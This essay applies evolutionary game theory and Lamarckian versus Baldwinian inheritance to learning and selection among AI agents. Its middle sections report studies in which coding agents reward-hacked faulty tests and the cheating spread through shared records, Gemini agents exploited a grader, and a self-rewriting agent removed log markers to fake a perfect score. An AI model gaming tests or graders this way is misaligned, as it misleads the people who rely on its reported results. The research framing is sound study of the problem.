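The definition extends the older concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is a way of playing a game that, once common, cannot be displaced by any rare alternative. The usual example is the hawk-dove game, in which two individuals contest a resource. A hawk fights for it, while a dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. The table shows what the row player earns.

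| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If a share $x$ of the population plays hawk, hawks earn $2 - 3x$ on average and doves earn $1 - x$. These payoffs are equal at $x = 1/2$. A strategy played by less than half the population earns more than the other, so the even mix is stable, and everyone in it earns 0.5 on average.

In 1981 the biologist Calvin Harley argued that an evolutionarily stable learning rule must lead its users to the stable strategy of the game. Suppose a rule led its users to play hawk only 30% of the time. Hawks would then earn 1.1 and doves 0.7, so the rule would not be stable, because a mutant that always played hawk would do better than the learners and spread.

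Harley also proposed a particular rule, the relative payoff sum. In the notation of Dridi and Lehmann, an individual keeps a running total $M_t(a)$ of what each action $a$ has earned it:

$$M_{t+1}(a) = \phi M_t(a) + \mathbf{1}(a, a_t)\,\pi_t, \qquad p_t(a) = \frac{M_t(a)}{\sum_k M_t(k)}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a memory factor of at most 1, $\pi_t$ is the latest payoff, and $\mathbf{1}(a, a_t)$ is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the others. With totals of 6 for hawk and 4 for dove, the individual plays hawk 60% of the time. If its memory factor is 0.9 and it earns 2 from playing hawk, the totals become 7.4 and 3.6, and the chance of hawk rises to 67%. The rule needs positive payoffs, since a negative total would give a negative probability.

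Learning can bring animals to stable behavior without selection. John Maynard Smith's *Learning the ESS* (1982) describes pairs of pigs in a box with a lever at one end and a food dispenser at the other. In pairs that settled into a routine, the dominant pig pressed the lever and ran to the food, while the subordinate pig waited beside the dispenser. As long as each press released enough food that some was left when the dominant pig arrived, neither pig had a reason to change.

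Harley's argument counts only the payoffs learners receive after they have learned, so it holds only if the learning period is short. Even then, an individual born with the stable strategy skips that period, and could displace the learners if the game never changed. Some games also have more than one stable strategy, and the argument doesn't determine which of them learners should reach.

The argument also doesn't single out the relative payoff sum, because many rules could lead to the same strategy. *A model for the evolution of reinforcement learning in fluctuating games* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2015) reviews earlier studies that disagree about which learning rules are stable. Hamblin and Giraldeau found that Harley's rule can be the stable one in a game where some individuals search for food and others steal it. Josephson found that rules which also count what untried actions *would* have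 earned are stable most of the time.

### Learning against the same partner

Harley's mutant can't affect the behavior of the population it faces, but when two learners meet repeatedly, each affects what the other learns. Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011), in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, simulated two learners playing hawk-dove against each other. Both began by playing hawk 10% of the time and moved together toward an even mix of hawk and dove. Then, by chance, one came to play hawk slightly more often. This made dove more rewarding for the other, and the difference grew until one always played hawk and the other always played dove. These learners never forgot a payoff. The study's linear approximation implies that fast enough forgetting would keep them near the even mix.

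Lasting pairs like these undermine Harley's conclusion. Suppose partners stay together for life and learn quickly. Two learners end up as a hawk and a dove, so they earn 1 each on average. An individual that always plays hawk earns 2 against a learner, and the learner earns 0 because its best response is to play dove. Two individuals that always play hawk earn −1 each. These are the four payoffs in the table above, with "learner" in place of "dove". Individuals that can't learn to stop playing hawk therefore have an advantage when their partners can adapt, and they invade a population of learners and spread until they make up half of it.

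More information can also be a disadvantage. Dridi and Lehmann compared trial-and-error learners, which learn only from the payoffs they receive, with learners that also know what the other action would have earned. The game they played switched over time between the Prisoner's Dilemma, hawk-dove and a coordination game. When learners met a new partner at each step, selection tended to favor the better-informed ones, although trial-and-error learners sometimes persisted at a low frequency. In repeated cooperative interactions with one partner, selection could favor trial-and-error learning even though the extra information carried no fitness penalty. This is probably because a better-informed learner sees after every round of mutual cooperation that defecting would have earned a higher payoff, while a trial-and-error learner repeats what worked.

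McAvoy and colleagues explain why selfish learners lose to learners that follow the fairness rule in the donation game, if they have enough time to learn. Two selfish learners who both defect are stuck, because either would lower its own payoff by cooperating first. A fairness learner in the same position has the same payoff as its partner, so it tries to raise the pair's total by occasionally cooperating. If its partner takes advantage, their payoffs diverge, and the fairness learner tries to close the gap instead. It ends up cooperating only if its partner does, so even a selfish partner earns the most by cooperating.

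The table gives rounded long-run payoffs when cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Selfish pairs earn so little because few of them reach mutual cooperation.

| | Against a fairness learner | Against a selfish learner |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness learner | About 1 | About 1 |
| Selfish learner | About 1 | Below 0.1 |

In every game that McAvoy and colleagues studied, a selfish learner earned at least as much as its fairness partner. Selfish learning can still die out, because selection compares averages across the whole population and selfish learners also meet each other. When 1% of the population uses the fairness rule, selfish learners average at most about 0.11, while fairness learners average about 1. When 90% use it, selfish learners average about 0.9, because nearly all their partners draw them into cooperation. The disadvantage of selfish learning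 therefore almost disappears once it is rare, and whether it dies out depends on differences too small to appear in the rounded table. In the simulations, those differences favored the fairness rule once learners had enough time.

Selfish learners can also miss gains in games with hardly any conflict. In one version of the Harmony game, two players who always cooperate earn 1 each. If they take turns defecting, the defector gets 0.5 and the cooperator 2, so they average 1.25 each. More than 99% of selfish pairs ended up earning 1 each, whereas more than 99% of pairs with one fairness learner learned to take turns.

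The fairness rule needs both of its aims, a high total payoff and equal payoffs. Learners that pursued only the total cooperated unconditionally and were exploited by selfish partners, while learners that pursued only equality ended up with equal but low payoffs. The rule also has no advantage where selfish pairs already reach the highest possible average payoff, as they do in some games that reward taking different roles. McAvoy and colleagues showed that selfish learning is often unstable, but they compared only a few rules, so they did not show that the fairness rule could resist every possible competitor.

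### Rogers's paradox

Learners can also save effort by copying others. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying may leave a population no better off, even though it spreads because it benefits those who copy. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) gives a numerical example. The best behavior changes with probability 0.01 at each step. An individual that investigates for itself finds the best behavior 66% of the time, and the effort reduces its benefit by 5%, so its average score is $0.95 \times 0.66 = 0.627$. Copying carries no such penalty, but it works only if the individual copied was right and the best behavior has not changed since.

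If everyone survives equally well, the steps are easy to follow. Let $x$ be the share of copiers and $Q$ the share of the population whose behavior is currently right. Copiers are right with probability $0.99Q$, so in the long run

$$Q = 0.66(1 - x) + 0.99\,xQ, \qquad Q = \frac{0.66(1 - x)}{1 - 0.99x}.$$

| Share who copy | Score of a copier | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.653 | 0.627 |
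| 50% | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| 81% | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| 95% | 0.549 | 0.553 |

The first copiers do better than those who investigate, because almost everyone they copy has fresh information and they give up nothing to get it. Copying therefore spreads, more copiers copy other copiers, and outdated behavior lasts longer before anyone checks it. Copying stops spreading at 81% of the population, when copiers' score has fallen to 0.627. Everyone then scores the same as they would if nobody copied. The population did better when half of its members copied, but each investigator could still gain by switching to copying.

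In the full simulations, the survival rates of 1,000 agents depended on whether their behavior was right. By Collins and colleagues' measure, collective understanding was 0.58 with or without copying.

They then added an AI system that anyone could consult for free and whose knowledge matched the population's average at the previous step. The equilibrium was still 0.58, because the AI's knowledge came only from what people had found out, and relying on it meant fewer people made discoveries themselves. Making the AI cheaper relative to human sources didn't change the result.

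One proposed remedy is selective copying, in which people consult the AI only when they expect it to do better than their own investigation. This greatly reduced their reliance on the AI but did not change the equilibrium. *Critical* copying, in which a person looks at the AI's answer first and investigates only if it is wrong, did raise the equilibrium. If everyone in the simplified example did this with each other's answers, 99% would be right. The improvement would be smaller in a less stable world, with about 80% right if the best behavior changed at half of all steps. But these figures assume that people can recognize a wrong answer without effort, and recognizing one is often the hardest part.

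Copilot's agents copy critically when they check a stored note against the lines of code it points to. This check can catch a note about version numbers that is no longer true. It is less useful for advice such as "this library is slow", which an agent can't verify by reading a few lines.

An AI that investigates for itself could also raise the equilibrium. In the simulations, such an AI helped substantially if its investigations took little effort and were usually right. If they took little effort but were often wrong, the population ended up worse off unless people copied critically. Current agents, which run code and test ideas, seem closer to this kind of AI than to one that only averages what people know.

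Collins and colleagues also modeled people who lose skill by relying on AI. Each use lowered a person's chance of investigating successfully by 10%, so seven uses cut it by more than half. The equilibrium then fell below the level that critical copying reached without this loss of skill. When people could also copy each other, which carried a larger penalty than using the AI but didn't reduce their skill, the population moved away from the AI and recovered. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) simulated an orchestrator that directs whom each agent learns from, which also raised the equilibrium well above the paradox's level. All of these models are very abstract, and none has been fitted to data on how people use AI.

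### Learning to carry out a strategy

So far, individuals have always carried out the action they chose. In *Nonlinear learning and learning advantages in evolutionary games*, they make mistakes that become rarer as they learn. In the paper's hawk-dove example, a complete novice plays hawk only 30% of the time when it intends to play hawk, and 60% of the time when it intends to play dove. As competence $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, these errors fall proportionally to zero.

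Selection acts on intentions, but payoffs depend on actions. The equilibria at different fixed levels of competence form a surprising sequence.

| Competence | Intended hawks who play hawk | Intended doves who play hawk | Intended hawks at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 48% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 47.5% | 45% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 30% | 57% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

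At a competence of $\lambda = 0.2$, everyone plays hawk less than half the time, so playing hawk does better than playing dove. Selection favors individuals who intend to play dove, because they accidentally play hawk more often than intended hawks play it. At 0.25, intended hawks are slightly more likely to play hawk, so selection favors them instead. Both intentions persist as they would among fully competent players only when $\lambda$ is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

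The speed of learning determines how long the population spends below that level. With the S-shaped learning curve in the study, the time needed to reach competence $\lambda^u$ is

$$t^u = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(b - \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{1 - \lambda^u}{\lambda^u}\right),$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the curve's steepness and midpoint, and $\alpha$ is the speed of learning relative to reproduction. For $a = 1$, $b = 5$ and $\lambda^u = 2/7$, this is 4.1 units of reproductive time if $\alpha = 1$, but 41 if $\alpha = 0.1$. The study calls this period an "evolutionarily weak phase". In a small population, a slow learner's weak phase could last long enough for one intention to disappear, and better execution later would not bring it back.

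In this model, the population becomes competent together. If operators kept replacing experienced AI agents with novices, average competence might never reach the critical level needed to end the weak phase.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Recent experiments show that AI agents can strongly influence one another's learning. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, with the designs and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop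 and report the fault.

When agents using the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents using the same model in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this largely to a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

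Agents in the same team might resemble each other for other reasons, so the best evidence comes from experiments that changed one part of the record at a time. With a single accepted cheat added to the record, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 96% of the time instead of 44%. The rate for gpt-4.1 rose to 86%, up from only 9% without the cheat, while gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

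Rejecting cheats only partly prevented other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. Agents could see from the record that cheating was tolerated and how to pass a test that honest code could not. This is a difficult case for critical copying, because an agent that judged a teammate's solution by the visible test would find that the cheat worked.

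Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Vaid did not assign cheating neighbors at random after the first one, so part of that gap could have other causes. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12%, but they were much less effective in teams whose record had already accepted a cheat. In those teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

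In a similar case, cheating spread without a planted cheater. According to Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the method spread in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents reported the cheating.

All of this learning in Vaid's experiments happened during deployment, within one generation. The models' weights stayed fixed, and agents changed their behavior because of what they read. The change in behavior often didn't last. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. In a separate experiment, agents were given a new problem in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent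 received only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a shared memory or a training set would have lasting effects.

The experiments don't test selection between generations, because nobody copied the models that scored well or retired those that scored badly. But they show that models differ in ways selection could act on, and that the behavior of other agents can expose those differences. Working alone, gpt-5.6-luna rarely cheated and would have looked much like Claude Opus 5.5. After seeing one accepted cheat, it would pass 96% of these faulty problems, while Claude Opus 5.5 would pass none. An operator who kept the model with the higher visible score would keep gpt-5.6-luna, the model that cheats, while one who used hidden tests of correct behavior would probably choose Claude Opus 5.5.

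## What changes when learning is inherited

The cheating in Vaid's networks disappeared when the agents moved to a second problem. If the trick had entered a shared memory or a later model's training data, new agents could have started with it. That would be *inherited learning*, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance. In the Price equation, inherited learning belongs to the transmission term, so it can change a population's average behavior even when every version leaves the same number of copies.

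Hinton and Nowlan gave a computational reason why organisms can't easily inherit learning. Suppose a bird has learned to open a nut, and some mechanism could rewrite the genes in its eggs. To pass on the skill, the mechanism would have to find the genetic changes that make a chick hatch with it. Genes affect behavior only through development and learning, so finding those changes would mean working backward through both processes, from the skill to the genes. Both are complicated and partly random, so even an exact description of the skill isn't enough to identify the genes that would produce it.

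AI developers can copy what a system has learned into its successors without calculating which genotype would produce it. A fine-tuned model's weights have the same format as the weights it started from, and an agent's memory is usually text. Some simulated robots do need the calculation. Luo, Miras and colleagues (2024), in *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments*, had to construct a mapping from learned controllers back to the robots' genotypes. de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, avoided this by putting the same small network in every block of a robot's body, so that a controller fits any body. Their robots that used reinforcement learning also had a second network, which estimated how good each action was. Its size depended on the body, so every newborn robot had to start with a new one. Similarly,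 a weight update made for one AI architecture doesn't fit another, but any model that can read a note can use it.

### How lessons reach later versions

Retained weight updates pass on learning most directly. Each of Cursor's checkpoints started from the previous one's weights, so it inherited what that checkpoint had learned from users' reactions. Lo and Zhao cite a related idea, population-based training, in which weak runs within a single training project copy the weights of strong ones and continue training from there.

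There is also good evidence that companies copy memory to successor models, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-4o. These transfers show that successors receive the memories, but not how much better the successors work with them.

Companies can also train later models on deployment logs, which record what a system did and how users responded. Cursor did this with Composer by adjusting the old model's weights, so this channel overlapped with the first. A company could instead use the logs to train a model from another lineage. Context distillation could also put a predecessor's notes into a successor's weights, although the experiments with it don't show that any company does this.

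There is only indirect evidence that models pick up habits from earlier models' output in their training data. In GitHub's experiment, developers merged more than 80% of the changes the coding agent proposed, so agents' code does end up in working codebases. A later model trained on that code could pick up the agent's habits, even if another company built the model and nobody intended the transfer. Developers filter what gets passed on by rejecting code they dislike, but they let through mistakes they don't notice. The size of the effect is hard to measure because code often has no record of which model wrote it.

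### Keeping lessons or discarding them

Computer scientists have compared two ways of combining learning with evolutionary search. In both, selection acts on a design's score after it has learned. Lamarckian search then writes the learned improvements into the design, so its offspring inherit them. Baldwinian search passes on the original design without them.

Inheriting learned improvements can cause a population to get stuck on a mediocre solution. Whitley, Gordon and Mathias (1994) showed in *Lamarckian evolution, the Baldwin effect and function optimization* that this happens on some problems with Lamarckian search, which passes on those improvements, while Baldwinian search, which does not, finds the best solution.

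In the block problem that Benito and colleagues studied, Baldwinian search can move from 0000 toward 1111 one bit at a time, because learning undoes the early steps only for scoring and the design keeps them. Lamarckian search writes 0000 back into the design, which erases each step, so three of the four bits have to change at once. For blocks of length $k$ in a string of $n$ bits, the expected number of rounds for Lamarckian search grows as $n^k$, which is better than no learning by only a factor of $n$. If every learning step requires $n$ tests, that advantage disappears.

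Their experiments on graphs gave more mixed results. On large random graphs, Baldwinian search found sets of 42.1 unconnected points on average, while Lamarckian search found sets of 37.8. Baldwinian search did better on five of the six collections of graphs, and the sixth was nearly a tie. The two methods did about equally well on another problem, dividing a graph's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In the first problem, the learning step only removed points from invalid sets. Lamarckian search passed on the reduced sets, so it lost points that a later change might have made usable. A better learning step might therefore narrow the gap.

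Other studies found little difference between passing on learned changes and discarding them. *Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect in Evolutionary Neural Networks* describes early work by Gruau and Whitley in which the two methods were equally effective. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) also reports comparable performance whether or not networks passed on the changes they made during a trial, which suggests that most of the benefit came from learning within the trial. In *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023), the costs of learning and replication affected which method did best.

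Inheritance is most useful when relearning is slow. In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, Wu, Li and Yu (2026) simulated individuals that could rest, harvest food or divide, and that learned which action worked best in each situation. Parents passed on part of what they had learned until the population had made 512 transfers. All 20 populations went on to fill at least 95% of the available space. When the researchers erased the inherited preferences of all individuals born after the last transfer, only 6 of 20 populations reached 95%. When those newborns also learned four times as fast, all 20 reached it, taking only about a third longer than equally fast learners that kept their preferences.

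Wu and colleagues also found that the benefit of inheritance depended heavily on what they compared it with. They replaced the inherited lessons with random changes of the same size. When these changes could affect any situation, including ones that individuals could never encounter, at most 2 of 20 populations succeeded. When they affected only the situations that the parent's lessons had covered, 18 of 20 succeeded, but took about three times as long on average as populations that inherited real lessons. The first comparison alone would have made the content of the lessons seem far more important than it was.

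Inheriting real lessons could be worse than inheriting random changes if the transfers stopped too early. In one version with a limit of 1,024 transfers, populations with real lessons reached the limit after 134 rounds on average, compared with 724 for those with random changes. Newborns after that point could inherit only what those early generations had passed on. None of the 20 populations with real lessons filled the space, while 14 of the 20 with random changes did.

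### Inheriting lessons in a changing environment

What a parent learns helps its offspring only if it still applies to them. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) found that Lamarckian inheritance became more favorable as successive environments became more alike. *On the Adaptive Disadvantage of Lamarckianism in Rapidly Changing Environments* (Paenke, Sendhoff and colleagues, 2007) found that Lamarckian inheritance speeds up adaptation to a new environment but may leave a population less prepared for the next change.

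Yet Luo and colleagues' simulated robots did better with inherited learning even though their environment changed. *Lamarck's Revenge* (2023), an earlier paper by Luo, Miras and colleagues, attributes a similar advantage to newborn robots having brains that suit their bodies better. De Bruin and colleagues suggest that the studies' results differ because they involve different kinds of change. In their experiments, the bodies of soft robots evolved for 100 generations, and each robot had 50 attempts to learn to move. On rugged ground, inherited learning helped no matter how much the terrain changed between generations, because a good way of walking on one rough surface also works on another.

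When the goal alternated between left and right every generation, inherited learning did worse, because each robot started with a controller trained to go the wrong way. Adding a sensor that indicated the correct direction restored inherited learning's advantage. Among robots that learned by reinforcement, those with inherited controllers went from the worst performers to the best. Inherited learning therefore did worse only when the changes both demanded opposite behavior and left the robots unable to tell which behavior was needed. Copilot's memories have something like this sensor, because each fact belongs to a particular repository and an agent working elsewhere won't apply it by mistake.

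*Neuroevolution Arena* shows that the measure of success can also affect which method looks better. Its simulated cells, each with its own neural network, compete for space. In one regime, the networks change only through evolution. In the other two, some or all layers also learn, and offspring inherit the learned inner layers but get a new random output layer. With small networks, the learning regimes reached average training scores of about 335,000 and 299,000, compared with 150,000 for evolution alone. But when the networks competed against each other with frozen weights, small networks that had only evolved won 11 of 15 comparisons, the most of any group, while large networks that had only evolved won 2.

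These rankings are weak evidence because each condition had only three training runs, and only 4 of the 15 pairings favored the same side in all three. Freezing the weights also stopped the learners from adapting to an opponent. Both learning regimes passed on learned weights, so the study doesn't compare Lamarckian with Baldwinian inheritance.

### Lo and Zhao's model

Lo and Zhao consider a simpler question: how quickly does a population recover when the best behavior changes once and then stays the same? In their model, each individual chooses action $a$ with probability $f$ and action $b$ otherwise. In each generation, the environment rewards $a$ with probability $p$ and $b$ otherwise, and it rewards the same action for everyone. Individuals that choose the rewarded action leave $m$ offspring, and the rest leave none. A large lineage therefore multiplies by $mf$ or $m(1-f)$, and its expected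 log growth is

$$\log m + p \log f + (1-p)\log(1-f).$$

Growth is highest at $f = p$. If the environment rewards $a$ 60% of the time, the best lineage has 60% of its members choose $a$. One that always chose $a$ would die out the first time the environment rewarded $b$. *Growth regret* is the expected log growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently:

$$\mathcal{R}_p(f) = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

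Regret is the KL divergence between the environment's probabilities and the lineage's, which is the same measure that context distillation minimizes. Near the optimum it is approximately $(f-p)^2/2p(1-p)$, so halving the gap between $f$ and $p$ reduces regret to about a quarter.

In their numerical example, $p$ changes from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 belongs to an adapted lineage that already uses 0.60, and the rest still use 0.40. Lo and Zhao compare three mechanisms:

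- In Darwinian evolution, behavior within each lineage stays fixed, and only the lineages' shares change.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the majority also learns. Each generation closes a fraction $\lambda$ of its remaining gap to 0.60 and passes on the result.
- In agent-directed evolution, the majority first generates $n$ variants of its behavior. Each closes a random fraction of the gap, between 0 and $\rho$. An outside evaluator keeps the best variant, which then learns as in Lamarckian evolution.

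The table gives results for $\lambda = 0.10$, $\rho = 0.5$ and one variant per generation. A long-run rate of $\kappa$ means that regret eventually shrinks to $e^{-\kappa}$ times its previous value each generation.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Generations to 10% of initial regret | To 1% | To 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | $2\Delta = 0.162$ | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | $-2\log(1-\lambda) = 0.211$ | 11 | 22 | 33 |
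| Agent-directed | $-2\log(1-\lambda) + 2G_n(\rho) = 0.824$ | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |

Here $\Delta = \mathcal{R}_{0.6}(0.4) = 0.081$ is the adapted lineage's initial growth advantage, about 8% per generation. The gain from search is $G_n(\rho) = \mathrm{E}[-\log(1-\rho U^*)]$, where $U^*$ is the largest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1.

Most of the 145 Darwinian generations pass while the adapted lineage is still rare. The natural logarithm of its size relative to the majority rises by an average of 0.081 per generation. Growing from 1 in 10,000 to half the population requires a rise of about 9.2, which takes about 114 generations. For most of that time, the population performs almost as badly as at the start. If the adapted lineage were ten times rarer, recovery would take about 28 generations longer.

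Learning removes this delay because the whole majority improves at once. After 22 generations, the majority's gap is $0.9^{22}$ of the original, or just under 10%, which brings regret down to 1%. The number of adapted individuals at the start hardly matters.

Learning also weakens selection, because the adapted lineage's advantage shrinks as the rest of the population's behavior improves. After 11 generations, the advantage has fallen from 8% to less than 1%. In a typical run, the lineage's share would rise from 0.010% to only about 0.015% before selection practically stopped. The hiding effect lasts here because the majority's descendants inherit the improved behavior.

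Slow inherited learning can be worse than none. At $\lambda = 0.01$, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations to reach 1% of the initial regret, compared with 145 for selection alone. The learning weakens selection by reducing the adapted lineage's advantage, and it is too slow to make up for this. Lamarckian evolution has the higher long-run rate only if $\lambda$ exceeds $1 - e^{-\Delta}$, which is 7.8% here.

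The Darwinian population never learns, so the difference between 145 and 22 generations reflects both learning and its inheritance. To separate them, suppose each generation of the majority learned a tenth of the way from 0.40 to 0.60, reaching 0.42, but its offspring started again at 0.40. By the same arithmetic, selection would need about 175 generations to bring regret down to 1%, compared with 145 without learning. In this example, learning speeds up adaptation only if later generations inherit it.

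Search shortens the process further, but with diminishing returns. Reaching 1% takes 6.2 generations with one variant, 4.1 with five and 3.9 with ten. If a variant can close the whole gap ($\rho = 1$), the gain from $n$ variants is $1 + \frac12 + \cdots + \frac1n$, which grows without limit as $n$ increases. Otherwise, the gain can't exceed $-\log(1-\rho)$. If each variant uses 5% of the resources of a round of learning, the number of variants that keeps total resource use lowest is nine when $\rho$ is 1, but it drops to five when $\rho$ is 0.5 and to three when $\rho$ is 0.2. An agent that minimizes resource use therefore searches less on harder problems. A developer who cares only about speed would use as many variants as possible. Lo and Zhao compare this to OpenAI's use of roughly 10,000 agents at once to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion,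 in September 2026.

### When the evaluation target is wrong

So far the evaluator's target has been the best behavior. Now suppose the target is 0.55 when the right value is still 0.60. Lo and Zhao prove that search and learning approach the wrong target at the same long-run rate as they would the right one, and that more variants still speed them up. The majority's regret falls toward zero when measured against the evaluator's target, but its true regret settles at $\mathcal{R}_{0.6}(0.55) \approx 0.0051$.

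Only selection can correct this error, by spreading the adapted lineage, which now has an advantage of about 0.5% per generation. Starting from 1 in 10,000, the lineage would need about 1,800 generations to become half the population. With a new version every eight weeks, that is nearly 280 years. If the evaluator's target were 0.50 instead, the correction would take only about 460 generations. The smaller error reduces growth less per generation but lasts proportionally longer, so the total growth lost is about the same.

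The Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents rewrite their own code, had a flawed evaluation. One of its tests used markers in a log to detect whether an agent had invented a tool's results. Lo and Zhao recount that a descendant agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. A search that kept the highest scorers would have spread this trick to later agents.

In the model, selection can correct the mistake because reproduction depends on the real environment, not on the evaluator. AI companies may lack this protection because they can use the same tests to train a model and to decide which version to keep. An evaluator with a target of 0.55 would rate the adapted lineage below the majority, and a company that trusted that rating would remove the only lineage with the right behavior. Customers' choices are a separate check, but customers can also reward the wrong behavior. Composer, for example,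 learned to ask needless questions because customers' reactions rewarded them.

### How far the assumptions hold

The model assumes that learning always moves toward its target, by the same fraction of the gap each time. Real agents learn from limited and sometimes misleading experience. Suppose each generation's learning also added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, which the whole majority inherited. Errors would build up until learning removed them as fast as they arrived, and average regret would settle at about

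$$\frac{0.02^2}{1 - 0.9^2} \times \frac{1}{2(0.6)(0.4)} \approx 0.0044.$$

This is about 5% of the initial regret, so learning alone would not bring average regret down to 1%. Selection would keep favoring the adapted lineage, but by only about 0.4% per generation. These results also depend on the assumption of a single, permanent change. When the robots' goal alternated every generation, each generation inherited lessons for the wrong goal.

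Lo and Zhao also assume that the adapted lineage survives and never changes its behavior. In practice, a company might have retired it before anyone needed it. The population could then never recover through selection alone, because there would be no adapted lineage to spread. Recovery through learning toward the right target would still take about 22 generations. But with a wrong target, the whole population would approach 0.55 and stay there, because no adapted lineage would be left to replace it.

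Learning makes this kind of retirement more likely. Once the majority has almost caught up, the adapted lineage looks redundant, and a company that wants to maintain fewer models has little reason to keep it. If the company preserves the weights of retired models, as Anthropic does, it could bring the lineage back, but someone would first have to discover that the evaluation was wrong.

Finally, the model assumes that an individual's payoff doesn't depend on what others do. The environment rewards $a$ 60% of the time whether few or many choose it. If $a$ meant running tests on a shared machine at a quiet hour, its chance of success would fall as more agents chose it. Suppose this chance is 0.60 when 40% of the population chooses $a$, and drops by half a percentage point for each additional percentage point of the population that does. Learners that started at 0.40 would then stop at about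 0.53, where their behavior matches the chance of success. The lineage at 0.60 would no longer match it, and selection would disfavor that lineage even though its behavior hadn't changed.

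## When AI systems change the environment that selects them

When many agents move their work to the same quiet hour, the crowding ends as soon as some of them change their schedules. Other effects last longer. Coding agents leave code and notes that later agents have to work with, and a user who has watched an agent fail may give it only easy tasks for months. *Eco-evolutionary feedback* occurs when a population changes its environment and the changed environment alters selection on that population, with both changes happening at comparable speeds.

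For this to happen, the AI systems and their environment have to affect each other. In de Bruin and colleagues' experiments, the terrain changed, but the robots had no effect on it. The model in *Nonlinear eco-evolutionary games with global environmental fluctuations and local environmental feedbacks* has both a global environment that affects the players from outside and a local one that they reshape.

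Learning becomes part of the feedback only if it changes an individual's behavior in a way that alters the environment. Yamamichi (2022), in *How does genetic architecture affect eco-evolutionary dynamics?*, notes that some studies describe evolution, plasticity and learning with the same equation and vary only the speed. But an individual that learns can respond directly, without one type having to outgrow another as selection requires.

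For microbes that compete for a nutrient, De Gioia (2026), in *Natural Selection as a Process That Increases Metabolic Entropy Production?*, compares the speeds with the ratio

$$\delta = \frac{\tau_{\text{eco}}}{\tau_{\text{evo}}},$$

where $\tau_{\text{eco}}$ is the time the environment needs to settle and $\tau_{\text{evo}}$ is the time selection needs to change the population noticeably. If $\delta$ is far below 1, fast-slow reasoning applies and a modeler can treat the environment as settled. If it is near 1, the modeler has to follow both at once. If it is far above 1, the population changes first and the environment lags behind.

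### Algae that evolve while rotifers eat them

In *Rapid evolution drives ecological dynamics in a predator–prey system*, Yoshida, Jones, Ellner and colleagues (2003) grew algae with rotifers, tiny animals that eat them. They used chemostats, vessels with a steady inflow of nutrients and outflow of liquid and organisms. In some vessels all the algae belonged to one clone, so selection had almost no genetic variation to act on. Other vessels held several clones, whose proportions could change as the rotifers fed.

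With one algal clone, the rotifers and algae went through ordinary predator–prey cycles, in which predators peak about a quarter of a cycle after their prey. With several clones, the cycles were longer and the rotifers peaked half a cycle after the algae, when algae were scarcest.

The algal clones differed in how well they resisted the rotifers, and the resistant ones competed less well for nutrients. When rotifers were common, resistant algae spread. The algae then recovered, but the rotifers kept declining because the resistant algae were poor food. Once rotifers were rare, the less resistant algae took over again, and only then could the rotifers recover.

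*Cryptic Population Dynamics*, a later study of the same system, reports that experiments ruled out several other explanations, including changes in the algae's nutritional quality and in rotifer egg survival. According to Yamamichi, experiments in which individual algae could switch on a defense did not produce these half-cycle lags. The lag therefore seems to come from selection between clones rather than from individual algae changing their defenses.

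*Cryptic Population Dynamics* also shows how such a loop can go unnoticed. In some vessels, a rise in one type of alga almost exactly balanced a fall in another. The total stayed nearly constant while the number of rotifers went up and down, so counting only the total would have suggested that rotifers hardly affected the algae.

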